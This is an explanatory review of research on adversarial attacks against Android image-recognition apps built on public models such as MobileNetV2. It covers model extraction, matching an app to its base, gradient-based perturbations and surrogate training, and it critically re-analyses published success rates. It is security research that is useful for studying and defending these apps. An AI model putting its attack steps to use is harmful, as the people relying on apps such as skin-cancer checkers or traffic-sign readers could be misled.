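# Adversarial attacks on Android apps through the public models they are built on

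## Why does a public base model help someone attack an app?

Many Android apps use a neural network to recognise things in pictures, such as plants, faces, traffic signs or marks on the skin. The network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Some apps send each picture to a server that runs the network. Others include the network in the app and run it on the phone, which avoids the delay of a round trip, works without a connection and keeps the user's pictures on the device. Google's *Build once, run everywhere*, a page about its LiteRT software for running models on phones, puts the number of applications using LiteRT at more than 250,000. LiteRT was formerly called TensorFlow Lite, or TFLite, and most of the research still uses the old name.

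Few app developers train a neural network from scratch. Most download a public one, called the base model, and retrain part of it for their own task. Google's quick-start guide, for example, has developers download a pretrained MobileNetV2, a compact network that sorts pictures into 1,000 everyday categories. This saves a lot of work, but anyone else can download the same file, and the app's model still contains much of it. An attacker who wants the app to misread a picture can therefore study the public model, find a small change to the picture that disrupts it, and try the altered picture on the app.

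### What an Android package contains

An Android app is delivered as a package that freely available tools can unpack. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) used one such tool, Apktool. The package contains resource files, compiled code (in .dex files) and a manifest, which describes the app to the operating system. If the app runs its own model, the package usually contains that too, in a file identifiable by its .tflite ending. It often also includes a label file, which lists the categories the model can output. The label file matches an output such as "class 17" to a name and hints at the kind of pictures the developer used to train the model.

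A phone that makes its own predictions needs a complete model file. *SoK*, a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists what such files encode: the network's structure, its trained weights, the operations it performs and the shape of its input and output. A developer can encrypt the file, but the app must decrypt it before use, and the survey describes tools that copy the decrypted model from memory while the app runs. Attackers often don't need these tools, because most model files in app packages are not encrypted or disguised, according to earlier work that Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) cite in *Robustness of on-device Models*.

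So the attacker may have the app's own model, including its weights, but the file provides no way to compute gradients, which most attacks need. Training software computes them by working backwards through a network, from an error in the output to the contribution of every number that went in. A phone only runs the network forwards, and a TFLite file supports nothing else. Huang and Chen explain that Google's official tool for turning such a file back into a trainable model has been obsolete since version 1.9 of TensorFlow, the parent software. Handwritten conversion rules go out of date and fail on operations that a developer has customised. The obstacle is a lack of tools, since the file contains all the weights, and later researchers did rebuild files so that gradients could be computed. For an attacker without such tools, the public base model is the obvious substitute because it comes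 in a trainable form that allows gradients to be computed.

### Adversarial examples, gradients and budgets

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Attackers usually try to alter pictures so slightly that a person notices little or nothing. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one.

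To find the change, the attacker turns the training procedure around. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label, and adjusts the weights to bring it down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe:

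$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and x′ the altered picture. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

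Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes can fool a neural network because it behaves in a largely linear way, and in a linear sum small changes add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. The input to Google's sample MobileNetV2 measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives an attacker 150,528 values to change. Random noise has no such effect, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. With ε set to 0.25, the one-step method raised a simple classifier's error on handwritten digits to 99.9%. That is a large ε, but people can still read digits altered that much.

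The gradient-sign method is designed for speed, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it is not designed to find the smallest change that works. Iterative methods take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the total change to the same limit. Optimisation-based methods search for a misclassified picture as close as possible to the original.

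Closeness can be measured in several ways. The budget ε above caps the change to any single pixel. Other measures add up the change over the whole picture or estimate how much distortion a person would see. A success rate means little without the budget and the measure used, and rates under different measures can't be compared directly.

Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send in pictures and read the answers. A grey-box attack falls between the two. Huang and Chen put attacks on an extracted TFLite model in this category because the attacker can read the model's weights but cannot use it to compute the gradients an attack needs.

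An attacker who can't get the target model's gradients can make the adversarial example on a different model that they fully control, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also fools the target. This carryover is called transfer. It happens even between models developed separately, and NIST cites evidence that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. An app's model and the public model it was built on have much more in common than separately developed models do.

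### Transfer learning

Adapting a trained network to a new task is called transfer learning (the "transfer" is of skill between tasks, not of attacks between models). *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure. The developer copies every layer of the base model except the last, whose outputs correspond to the base model's own categories, and adds a new, untrained last layer with one output for each new category. The developer then trains the resulting network on new pictures while freezing some of the copied layers, which means keeping their weights fixed.

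In feature extraction, the developer leaves every copied layer unchanged and trains only the new final classifier. The copied layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, which the classifier uses to classify the picture. In deeper fine-tuning, the developer also retrains some or all of the copied layers.

Whether a developer should freeze the public model's layers (feature extraction) or retrain them depends mostly on the task and the number of pictures available. Wang and colleagues adapted a public face-recognition network to 65 new people and got 98.55% accuracy with feature extraction, against 75.85% when they retrained every layer. For flowers, starting from a network trained on general photographs, full retraining did better, with 95.59% against 43.63% for feature extraction. Freezing works better when data is scarce. When they cut the face pictures from 90 per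 person to 50, feature extraction still reached 97.69%, while unfreezing two more layers lowered accuracy to 19.1%. A small developer with a few dozen pictures per category therefore has good reason to leave the public layers unchanged.

### A worked example

Take a toy picture of 200 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A frozen layer from a public base model computes two features. Feature A adds up the brightness of 50 pixels and subtracts that of 50 others; feature B does the same with the remaining 100 pixels. A photograph of a ripe mango gives A = 300 and B = 100. On top of this layer an app developer has trained a new classifier, which computes the score

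$$s = 2A - B - 100$$

and labels the fruit "ripe" if s is positive and "spoiled" if not. For the photograph, s = 600 − 100 − 100 = 400, so the app shows "ripe".

The attacker has the public layer but has never seen the formula for s. The attacker can change each pixel by at most two brightness steps and tries to push A down and B up. The gradient of A − B is +1 or −1 at every pixel, so the attacker knows which way to move each one. Moving a hundred pixels two steps each shifts a feature by 200. Feature A falls to 100, B rises to 300, and the score becomes 200 − 300 − 100 = −200. The app now shows "spoiled", although no pixel has changed by more than two steps out of 255. Moving each pixel up or down two steps at random would typically have shifted each feature by about 20, and the label would not have changed.

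The attack depended partly on luck, because the score would have been 200 both before and after the change if the developer's formula had been A + B − 200. The attacker can avoid relying on luck by matching the features of a real picture. If a photograph of a spoiled mango has the features A = 100 and B = 300, the altered ripe mango matches it exactly, so every classifier built on this layer must give the two pictures the same label, whatever its formula.

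If the developer also retrains the feature layer, some of its signs may reverse, say 30 of the 100 in each feature. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the unaltered photograph still gives 300 for A and 100 for B. The attacker's old alteration now helps at 70 pixels and hurts at 30, so each feature moves by only 2 × (70 − 30) = 80. A falls to 220, B rises to 180, and the score is 440 − 180 − 100 = 160, which is still "ripe". With only 10 reversed signs, the score would have dropped to −80 and the attack would have worked. It would also have worked on the 30-sign version if the attacker had doubled the budget to four steps, but the change would have been more visible. Retraining weakens the attack gradually, in proportion to how much the layer has changed from the public copy.

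### Laboratory attacks before 2021

Wang and colleagues carried out the real version of the mango trick. They took a source picture and a target picture of a different class, chose a layer K of the base model, and searched for an altered source whose features at that layer came as close as possible to the target's:

$$\min\; D\big(T_K(x'_s),\, T_K(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x'_s, x_s) < P$$

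T_K is the base model up to layer K, D is the distance between two lists of features, d is the visible distortion of the source picture, and P is the limit on that distortion. The attacker needs to know only which base model the developer adapted and which layers the developer froze. For an untargeted attack, the researchers tried five target pictures and kept the closest match.

| Task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
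|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The pattern fits the theory, though the rows also differ in their tasks, budgets and, in some cases, base models, not just in the number of frozen layers. The iris model was also so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance disrupted it, so its 100% success rate is uninformative. Better evidence comes from aiming the same attack at different layers of one model. For traffic signs, success peaked at the tenth layer, the last frozen one, and fell on both sides. For faces, success dropped to 1.2% when the attack targeted layers far below the last frozen one, at the tenth layer or lower.

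Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, using Carlini and Wagner's method to make ordinary adversarial examples against the base model's own categories. Fewer than 0.3% of these fooled the adapted models. The researchers attributed this to the new final layer, whose decision boundaries are in different places.

That result does not always hold. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) also used the base model's own classifier, and assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the new task, not even how many categories it has. The method finds which of the base's categories rank high for a picture and pushes the features towards one of them, in up to 80 small steps with a budget of 8/255. The victim was a network with all its convolutional layers frozen and a new classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack raised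 its error from 22.10% to 66.19%. The most likely reason for the contrast with Wang and colleagues is that Carlini and Wagner's method seeks the smallest change that crosses the base's boundary, whereas this one keeps moving the features as far as the budget allows. The victim was also fragile, since random noise of the same size raised its error to 44.38%. About half of the damage therefore needed no knowledge of the base.

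Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, also dropped the target picture and did not try to keep the image looking natural. They started from a blank image and altered it until one feature of the public face network became very large while the rest stayed near zero. A final classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so one very large feature is enough to produce a confident answer for whichever person has the largest weight on it. On models trained to recognize five people, 87.82% of the crafted images were classified as one of them with at least 99% confidence. With twenty people, the figure was 79.16%. For random photographs of strangers, it was 12.60%. Retraining more layers weakened the attack but did not stop it.

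These images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since they have no perturbation budget and nobody would mistake them for ordinary photographs. They are also easy to detect, because the researchers aimed for a feature value of 1,000, while the highest they saw for a normal face was about 47. Images held to a value of 50 almost never worked. The attack's low requirements carry over to other attacks. The attacker needed only the public layers beneath the new classifier, with no picture of any enrolled person and no knowledge of the classifier itself.

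All three studies assume that the attacker knows which base model the developer used. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can only query a model may be able to identify its base. For each candidate base, they crafted an image that drives all of the base's features to zero. A classifier built on that base then outputs only its fixed offsets, which are nearly equal, while one built on a different base gives its usual uneven scores. The test identified the right base for all seven models they tried. All seven were made by feature extraction, and the test does not work on models with deeper retraining.

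An attacker usually doesn't have to guess which public model an app is built on, because they can read the model file in the app. In 2021 Huang and colleagues, the first to attack models taken from real apps, compared each model layer by layer with those in Google's public library to find the closest match in structure. They then compared the weights, looking for a long unbroken run of identical layers, to see how much of the base model the developer had left unchanged.

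## Do adversarial images made on the base model fool the app's model?

Adversarial images made on the base model sometimes fool the app's model, and do so more often than images made on an unrelated model. In a study presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2021, Huang and colleagues tested models taken from real apps, altering 100 pictures with each of eleven attack algorithms. The app's model misread 23% of the altered pictures when they computed the alterations on the public model the app's developer had started from, and 7% when they used a randomly chosen public model. In a 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues describe the study as early work in a family of attacks that exploit the similarity between app models and public ones.

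### From 62,822 apps to ten models

The researchers collected 62,822 apps from Google Play, in categories where apps often handle pictures, such as photography, shopping and social media. A tool they wrote extracted any TFLite models and ran each one on random data to check that it worked. They found 267 working models in 101 apps, about one in 620 of those collected.

That count leaves out apps that only use other model formats. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) examined 334 apps that exist for both iPhone and Android. TFLite accounted for only about a fifth of the 1,642 models in the Android versions.

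Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from Google Mobile Vision, a ready-made kit that developers can add to an app. The researchers set these aside and compared each of the remaining 85 with the 91 models in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library. They used two scores. The first, structural similarity, treats each model as a list of layers, with a name, a shape and a number format for each. It depends on the longest series of layers that appears in the same order in both lists:

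$$\text{structural similarity} = \frac{2\,L_{\text{match}}}{L_1 + L_2}$$

Here L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of layers in the two models, and L_match is the number in the shared series. If two 66-layer models share 64 layers, the score is 128/132, or 97%.

The second score, parametric similarity, compares the two models' weights. The researchers went through the models layer by layer and divided the length of the longest unbroken run of identical pairs of layers by the total number of pairs. They calculated this score only for models whose structural similarity was at least 80%.

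The researchers judged 43 of the 85 models to be fine-tuned from a public one. Of these, 24 classify images, 11 detect objects, seven divide images into regions and one estimates body poses. MobileNet versions 1 and 2 were the base for 21 of the 24 classifiers. Six of the 43 had a parametric similarity above 95%, which is what feature extraction produces.

The paper gives two figures for the share of models that closely match the structure of a public one: 50.59% in the results, and 61.18% in the introduction and conclusion. The lower figure is better supported, since it equals 43 out of 85 and a breakdown by task also adds up to 43. The higher figure equals 52 out of 85. The researchers also report 52 non-identical models that closely resemble other models *in apps*, so they may have used the count from the wrong comparison. *Beyond the Model* (2023), a later paper on attacks against Android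 apps, repeats the higher figure as a share of 62,822 apps, although it is a share of 85 models.

### How the attack and its control worked

Huang and colleagues chose ten of the 21 MobileNet-based classifiers. For each one, they found ten pictures online that suited its task, such as ten kinds of plant for a plant identifier. They ran the eleven algorithms on the matching public model to make 110 altered pictures per app model, then fed these to the model from the app. Any wrong answer counted as a success, unless two researchers with experience in machine learning could see that the picture had been altered. The paper gives no figures on how often they rejected a picture.

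As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with a random public model. They call this a "blind" attack and the version that uses the right base model "targeted". These attacks were untargeted in the usual sense, so "matched" is a clearer name for the second.

The control matters because a fragile model, like the iris classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked, misclassifies images after almost any disturbance, whether or not the attacker knows its base. But the control is coarse, because a random model from the library differs from the right base in its weights and often in its structure or original task. The comparison therefore shows the value of having the right base instead of an arbitrary one, but it doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared structure. Using a separately trained MobileNet as the control would have helped to distinguish them.

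### Results for the ten models

Each rate in the table below is an average over the eleven algorithms, except in the last column, which gives the rate for the most successful algorithm on the matching base.

| Task of the app's model | Similarity to base | Matched attacks | Blind attacks | Best matched algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers | 98.46% | 57% | 31% | 90% |
| Pokémon characters | 96.67% | 45% | 20% | 70% |
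| Scenes | 81.27% | 28% | 2% | 70% |
| Plants | 74.96% | 27% | 15% | 60% |
| ImageNet categories | 48.03% | 26% | 0% | 50% |
| Products | 47.02% | 12% | 0% | 30% |
| Flowers | 46.61% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Actors | 45.55% | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| Traffic conditions | 44.97% | 7% | 0% | 30% |
| Spoiled fruit | 29.79% | 4% | 0% | 30% |

(ImageNet is the large public collection of labelled photographs on which Google trained MobileNet.)

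The table identifies models by task because the paper's list of apps is unreliable. The list puts file names under "App Name" and app names under "Model Name", and some of the pairings are doubtful. For example, a file with "letgo" in its name is listed with Taobao, a different shopping app. The paper's text also gives 8% as the lowest average for any model, but its results table shows 4% for the fruit model and 7% for traffic conditions.

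The matched attacks had a higher average than the blind ones on all ten models. If the choice of base made no difference, the chance of all ten going that way would be about one in a thousand, so this is the best-supported finding in the study. The results for individual algorithms are less impressive. Huang and colleagues report that the matched attack did as well as or better than the blind one in 99% of the 110 combinations of model and algorithm. It did better in 71, tied in 38 and did worse in one. In 26 of the ties, neither attack fooled the model even once.

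Huang and colleagues also report that they successfully attacked all ten apps. This is true in the limited sense that, for each model, at least one algorithm fooled it on at least two of the ten pictures. It doesn't mean that an attacker could make any of these apps misread any picture they chose. Only four of the 110 altered pictures fooled the fruit model, and nine of the eleven algorithms never fooled it. The best algorithm against the model that recognises actors fooled it on only two of the ten pictures.

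The average may still understate what a patient attacker could do. Someone with a copy of the app can try all eleven algorithms on their own phone and use whichever works, so the last column of the table is in some ways more realistic. Its figures are less certain, however, because each is the highest of eleven results on the same ten pictures, which favours lucky results. Even without that bias, three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

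### Which algorithms worked best

Two algorithms stood out on the matching base. One, listed as the "Inversion Attack", succeeded 40% of the time. The other, an iterative version of the gradient-sign method, succeeded 39% of the time and could change each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The one-step gradient-sign method, limited to about five levels, succeeded 27% of the time.

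Boundary, DDN and DeepFool, three algorithms that try to change the picture as little as possible, did little better than their blind versions (8% or 9% against 6%). Wang and colleagues had similarly found that attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change method almost never carried over from a base model to an adapted one.

But the algorithms were also allowed to change the picture by very different amounts, which partly explains their ranking. The three weak ones measured the change over the whole picture, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with limits from 0.5 to 2.5. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 2.5 is less than two brightness steps per value. Another iterative attack had a limit of 12 on the same measure, or about eight steps per value, and succeeded 29% of the time. The limit can also matter within one method. The iterative gradient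 method scored 39% with its cap of 13 steps, but only 17% in a version limited to a total change of 1, which is less than one step per value.

The result for the Inversion Attack is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly revises the picture by gradient descent, guided by the model's confidence. However, all eleven names in their table correspond to attacks in Foolbox, an open-source library of attack code, and Foolbox's Inversion Attack just turns a picture into its negative. They don't name the software behind their 2021 attacks, although two of them cite Foolbox for the attack code in their next study. If they used the Foolbox version, the alteration would not depend on the base model, and the matched and blind attacks should have scored the same, but they scored 40% and 7% respectively. Either the researchers ran a different algorithm under that name,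 or the two conditions differed in something besides the base model.

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, raises a similar question. Foolbox's version of this attack adds increasing amounts of random noise until the model it is running on misclassifies the picture. The base model therefore affects how much noise the attack adds, but not where it goes. Yet the matched version fooled the scene classifier on seven pictures out of ten, while the blind version never did. Part of the advantage of a matching base may therefore come from stopping at a more effective amount of noise. The main result holds without these two algorithms, with averages of 21% for matched attacks and 7% for blind ones.

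### Did the apps misread some pictures before anyone altered them?

The blind results for the two most exposed models look odd because they barely vary between algorithms that work in very different ways and with very different budgets. On the Pokémon model, all eleven blind attacks succeeded exactly 20% of the time. On the skin-cancer model, ten succeeded 30% of the time and one succeeded 40% of the time. The three smallest-change algorithms also succeeded exactly 20% and 30% of the time on these models, respectively, when the researchers used the matching base.

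The simplest explanation is that the Pokémon model misclassified two of its ten pictures, and the skin-cancer model three, before anyone altered them. Those pictures would then count as successes for every algorithm. The models may instead have classified these pictures correctly, but with so little confidence that any disturbance changed the answer. In either case, the attacker would not need to know the base model.

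The paper doesn't rule out the first explanation. Its background section defines an adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified picture. But Huang and colleagues write that they took random pictures from the internet and counted how many of the ten altered versions the model misread. They don't mention running the unaltered pictures through the models first. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) counted only the images that the target had classified correctly before the attack, which they describe as standard practice.

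The six models that no blind attack fooled are free of this problem. They classified all 660 of their blindly altered pictures correctly, so they almost certainly classified the originals correctly too. Matched attacks fooled them 74 times out of 660, an average success rate of 11%, which is about half the headline figure of 23%. The best algorithm on these six, the iterative gradient-sign method, reached 27%. These results are the cleanest evidence in the study that an attack made on the base model carries over to an app.

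If we assume that the two most exposed models misclassified the suspicious pictures from the start, and leave those pictures out, the matched success rate falls from 57% to 39% for the skin-cancer model and from 45% to 32% for the Pokémon model. These are still the two highest rates among the ten models.

### Does success rise with similarity to the base?

Theory predicts that adversarial images made on the base model will fool the app's model, as in the mango example. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its base and the average success rate of the matched attacks (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none). The Pokémon and skin-cancer classifiers rank highest. According to the researchers, both consist of Google's MobileNetV2 with only a new final classification layer.

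With only ten models, the correlation is quite uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.73 to 0.98 for its true value, assuming that the success rates are measured properly. Subtracting each model's blind rate, to isolate what the attacker gains from knowing the base, lowers the correlation to 0.77, with a range of about 0.27 to 0.94. After the subtraction, the top two models no longer stand out. The gain is 25 or 26 percentage points for the skin-cancer, Pokémon, scene and ImageNet models, though their similarity to the base ranges from 98% down to 48%. The correlation is higher, at 0.89, if the correction instead leaves out the pictures that the models may have misread from the start.

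The ranking in the table is also surprisingly neat for such a small test. The success rates follow the order of similarity exactly, from the fruit model to the skin-cancer model, although several neighbouring models differ by only one or two altered pictures out of 110. Ten pictures per model are too few to support such fine distinctions. They are also too few to support the researchers' description of the curve, in which success rises quickly between 40% and 50% similarity, slowly between 50% and 80%, and quickly again after that. Only one of the ten models lies between 50% and 80%.

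The paper doesn't specify which of its two similarity scores the table of ten models shows, but it must be the parametric one, because seven of the scores are below 80%, the minimum structural similarity the attack required. The parametric score depends on the longest unbroken run of identical layers, so very different models can get the same score. If a developer retrains only the middle layer of a 61-layer model, the longest run is 30 layers and the score is 49%. Retraining the last 31 layers also gives 49%, although far less of the base remains. Five of the ten models score between 45% and 48%, and we can't tell from those scores how much of the base each one kept.

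The ImageNet model has the same task and file name as Google's standard MobileNet version 1 with 8-bit weights, a compressed form meant for phones. If the developer used that file unchanged, its similarity to the public model should be 100%, unless the researchers compared it with an uncompressed copy. Attacks computed on an identical model should also have succeeded far more than 26% of the time, so the file may not be the standard one. Setting this model's similarity to 100% would lower the correlation only slightly, to 0.90.

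The ten models also differ in task, number of categories and probably quality. A poorly trained skin-cancer classifier would be easy to fool whatever its base. The data are consistent with MobileNet classifiers being more vulnerable when developers leave more of the base unchanged. But they are too limited to predict the success rate for another app from its similarity score, and they don't cover object detectors or the other kinds of model among the 43.

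### What other tests of base models have found

Research outside apps supports the idea that a shared origin helps an attacker. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) tested attacks on fine-tuned image networks and found that adversarial examples transferred better between networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studied vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It found that some methods of adapting a model keep its features closer to the original's, and it links this closeness to greater vulnerability to attacks made on the original.

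Mamede and colleagues provide the most careful comparison. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then tested attacks made on each detector against all the others, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Unlike the 2021 control, their study could compare pairs that shared one property with pairs that did not while holding the other properties fixed. With one attack method, sharing a network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With another, designed to produce changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise, shared pretraining had the largest effect, at 21 points. An app built on a public model shares both its design and its pretraining with that model. But all 60 detectors had the same task, whereas an app's model usually has different categories from its base.

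A retest of the 2021 attack suggests that the difference in task may matter a great deal. Huang and Chen developed an improved attack in 2022 and compared it with the original, which is computed on the base model alone. They trained their own target models and used 50 pictures per test, all of which the target had classified correctly before the attack. With MobileNetV2 as a fully frozen base, which gives a parametric similarity of about 98.7%, the original attack succeeded on 6% of aeroplane pictures, 14% of pictures of one kind of flower and 34% of stop sign pictures. With two other public base models, also frozen, it succeeded on 4% and 6% of the flower pictures. All these rates are well below the 57% and 45% of 2021, although the models were about as similar to their bases as the skin-cancer and Pokémon classifiers were. The budgets and algorithms also differed, so the gap has more than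 one possible cause.

Huang and Chen also retrained different numbers of MobileNetV2's layers, which comes closer to a direct test of the link between similarity and success. The original attack fooled the flower model 22% of the time with no layers retrained, 12% with 20 or 30, 20% with 40 and 16% with 60. Retraining 60 layers lowers the parametric similarity to roughly 60%, yet the attack succeeded on only three fewer pictures out of 50. Differences of that size could be chance, since an apparently identical set-up with no retrained layers scored 14% elsewhere in the paper. If similarity has an effect here, it is much weaker than the 2021 correlation suggests.

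Huang and Chen attribute the low success rates to the difference between the public model's task and the app's, so their improved attack starts by retraining the public model on pictures from the app's task. Wang and colleagues had offered a similar explanation, that the new final layer has different decision boundaries.

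## How much better does a surrogate trained for one class do, and against which real apps?

In laboratory tests, attackers who first retrained the public model on part of the app's task at least doubled their success rate. Huang and Chen raised it from 14% to between 36% and 44% for pictures of one kind of flower, and from 34% to between 72% and 78% for stop signs. They then tried the method, called Smart App Attack, on 53 apps from Google Play and report that it defeated 38, including a skin-cancer checker, a traffic-sign reader and an app that reads out the value of banknotes. The laboratory gain is probably real, though most of the evidence comes from the one kind of flower. The results on real apps are harder to judge because the paper gives success rates for only three of the 38.

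### How the attacker makes the surrogate

Smart App Attack starts in the same way as the 2021 attack, by extracting the app's model and finding its base in TensorFlow Hub. Huang and Chen replaced the earlier structural score with one that uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of layers into the other:

$$\text{structural similarity} = \frac{L_{\text{total}} - LD}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

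LD is the distance, and L_total is the number of layers in the two models together. A score of 80% or more still counts as a match. The paper doesn't specify whether replacing a layer counts as one edit or as two (a deletion and an insertion). If it counts as two, the formula gives the 2021 score. If it counts as one, the test is more lenient, since two models of equal length can differ in up to 40% of their layers and still match, compared with 20% under the 2021 score.

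The attacker then uses the parametric similarity to see which layers the developer retrained, and picks a class from the app's label file, such as melanoma or a stop sign, that the app should be made to misread. The attacker collects pictures of that class and one other, runs them through the app's model and keeps those it labels correctly. To build the surrogate, the attacker takes the same base model, freezes the same layers as the developer did and trains the rest on these pictures to tell the two classes apart. An attacker usually has far fewer pictures than the developer had, so Huang and Chen add rotated and mirrored copies.

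Huang and Chen write all this as an optimisation problem. The surrogate should be as similar as possible to the app's model in structure and weights, have a low loss on its training pictures, and be at least as accurate as the app's model on a separate set of test pictures. The test pictures are ones that the app's model has already classified correctly, so the surrogate has to classify every one of them correctly too. They don't report how accurate their surrogates were.

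The attacker alters a picture of the chosen class until the surrogate assigns it to the other class, then gives the altered picture to the app. Any wrong answer from the app counts as a success.

### Why the choice of second class matters

The default attack picks the second class arbitrarily, while the enhanced attack uses the class that the app's model most often confuses with the chosen one. To find it, the attacker feeds the app's model only pictures of the chosen class and counts the labels it returns. Huang and Chen give the example of a "no passing" traffic sign. The model labelled 532 pictures correctly but mistook 32 for one particular other sign, compared with 12 and 8 for two of the remaining signs. The attacker then trains the surrogate to tell "no passing" from the sign with 32 errors. The two signs look nearly identical, differing only in the shape of a red car.

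A toy example shows why this should help. Suppose an app gives a photograph of a bougainvillea 900 points for bougainvillea, 800 for anthurium and 300 for daisy, and the attacker can alter the photograph enough to cut bougainvillea's lead over one of the other two flowers by 200 points. A surrogate trained on bougainvilleas and daisies probably relies on some obvious difference, such as colour. An alteration made using it cuts the lead over daisy from 600 points to 400, so the app still identifies the flower as a bougainvillea. A surrogate trained on bougainvilleas and anthuriums has to learn finer differences. An alteration made using it only has to overcome a lead of 100 points, so the app's answer changes to anthurium.

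The attacker can't always guess the right class by eye. For bougainvillea, a person would have picked pelargonium as the closest match, but the model's errors pointed to anthurium. Huang and Chen suggest that people compare whole flowers, while the model may rely on details such as texture.

### The laboratory tests

Huang and Chen tested both kinds of surrogate alongside the original attack, with 50 pictures per test, and varied one thing at a time. They built the targets from three public base models, MobileNetV2, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, and trained them on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 traffic signs) or Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower). They picked one class at random from each dataset to attack, which gave them aeroplanes, stop signs and bougainvilleas.

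The table compares images made on the unmodified base model, as in 2021, with images made on the two kinds of surrogate. Unless the first column lists something different, the target is a MobileNetV2 with every base layer frozen, and the attack algorithm is what the paper calls "clipping-aware noise".

| Test | Base model alone | Surrogate, arbitrary second class | Surrogate, most-confused class |
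|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Flowers, ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Aeroplanes | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Stop signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers, 10 layers retrained | 16% | 52% | 58% |
| Flowers, 20 layers retrained | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| Flowers, 30 layers retrained | 12% | 50% | 56% |
| Flowers, 40 layers retrained | 20% | 58% | 66% |
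| Flowers, 50 layers retrained | 14% | 50% | 60% |
| Flowers, 60 layers retrained | 16% | 56% | 62% |
| Flowers, gradient-sign method | 16% | 34% | 40% |
| Flowers, Carlini and Wagner's method | 4% | 12% | 20% |

The three attacks rank in the same order in all 13 rows. Training a surrogate against an arbitrary class adds 8 to 42 percentage points to the success rate. Choosing the most-confused class adds only another 6 to 10 points, or three to five pictures out of 50.

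However, eleven of the rows concern bougainvilleas, so we don't know how the attack would do on the other 101 flowers. The results for aeroplanes and stop signs show how much the class and the task can matter. Huang and Chen attribute the high rate for stop signs to the similarity of traffic signs, which makes them easy to confuse. That would also explain why images made on the base model alone did best on this task.

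The base model matters too, as the attack succeeded about twice as often on MobileNetV2 as on the other two. Huang and Chen suggest that more accurate models are more sensitive to alterations, since their MobileNetV2 target was the most accurate of the three, at 86.08%. But the ResNet50V2 target, with 82.45% accuracy, was hardly easier to fool than the InceptionV3 target, with 73.73%. They also conclude that the attack's effectiveness is unrelated to the choice of base model. This seems inconsistent with their own figures and with a defence they propose later, which relies on the attack working less well across different base models.

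### How much do the results vary from run to run?

The first row of the table appears in the paper four times, because Huang and Chen used the same combination of base, flower, frozen layers and algorithm as a reference point in each series of tests. The four versions differ slightly:

| Series | Base model alone | Surrogate, arbitrary second class | Surrogate, most-confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
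| Base models | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| Datasets | 14% | 38% | 48% |
| Retrained layers | 22% | 36% | 48% |
| Algorithms | 14% | 36% | 46% |

The surrogates' results vary by only one or two pictures out of 50, while the results of the attack on the base model vary by four. So one of the paper's main claims, that the new attack has more than twice the success rate of the old one, fails in the third version, where the new attack succeeds 36% of the time and the old one 22%, a ratio of only 1.6.

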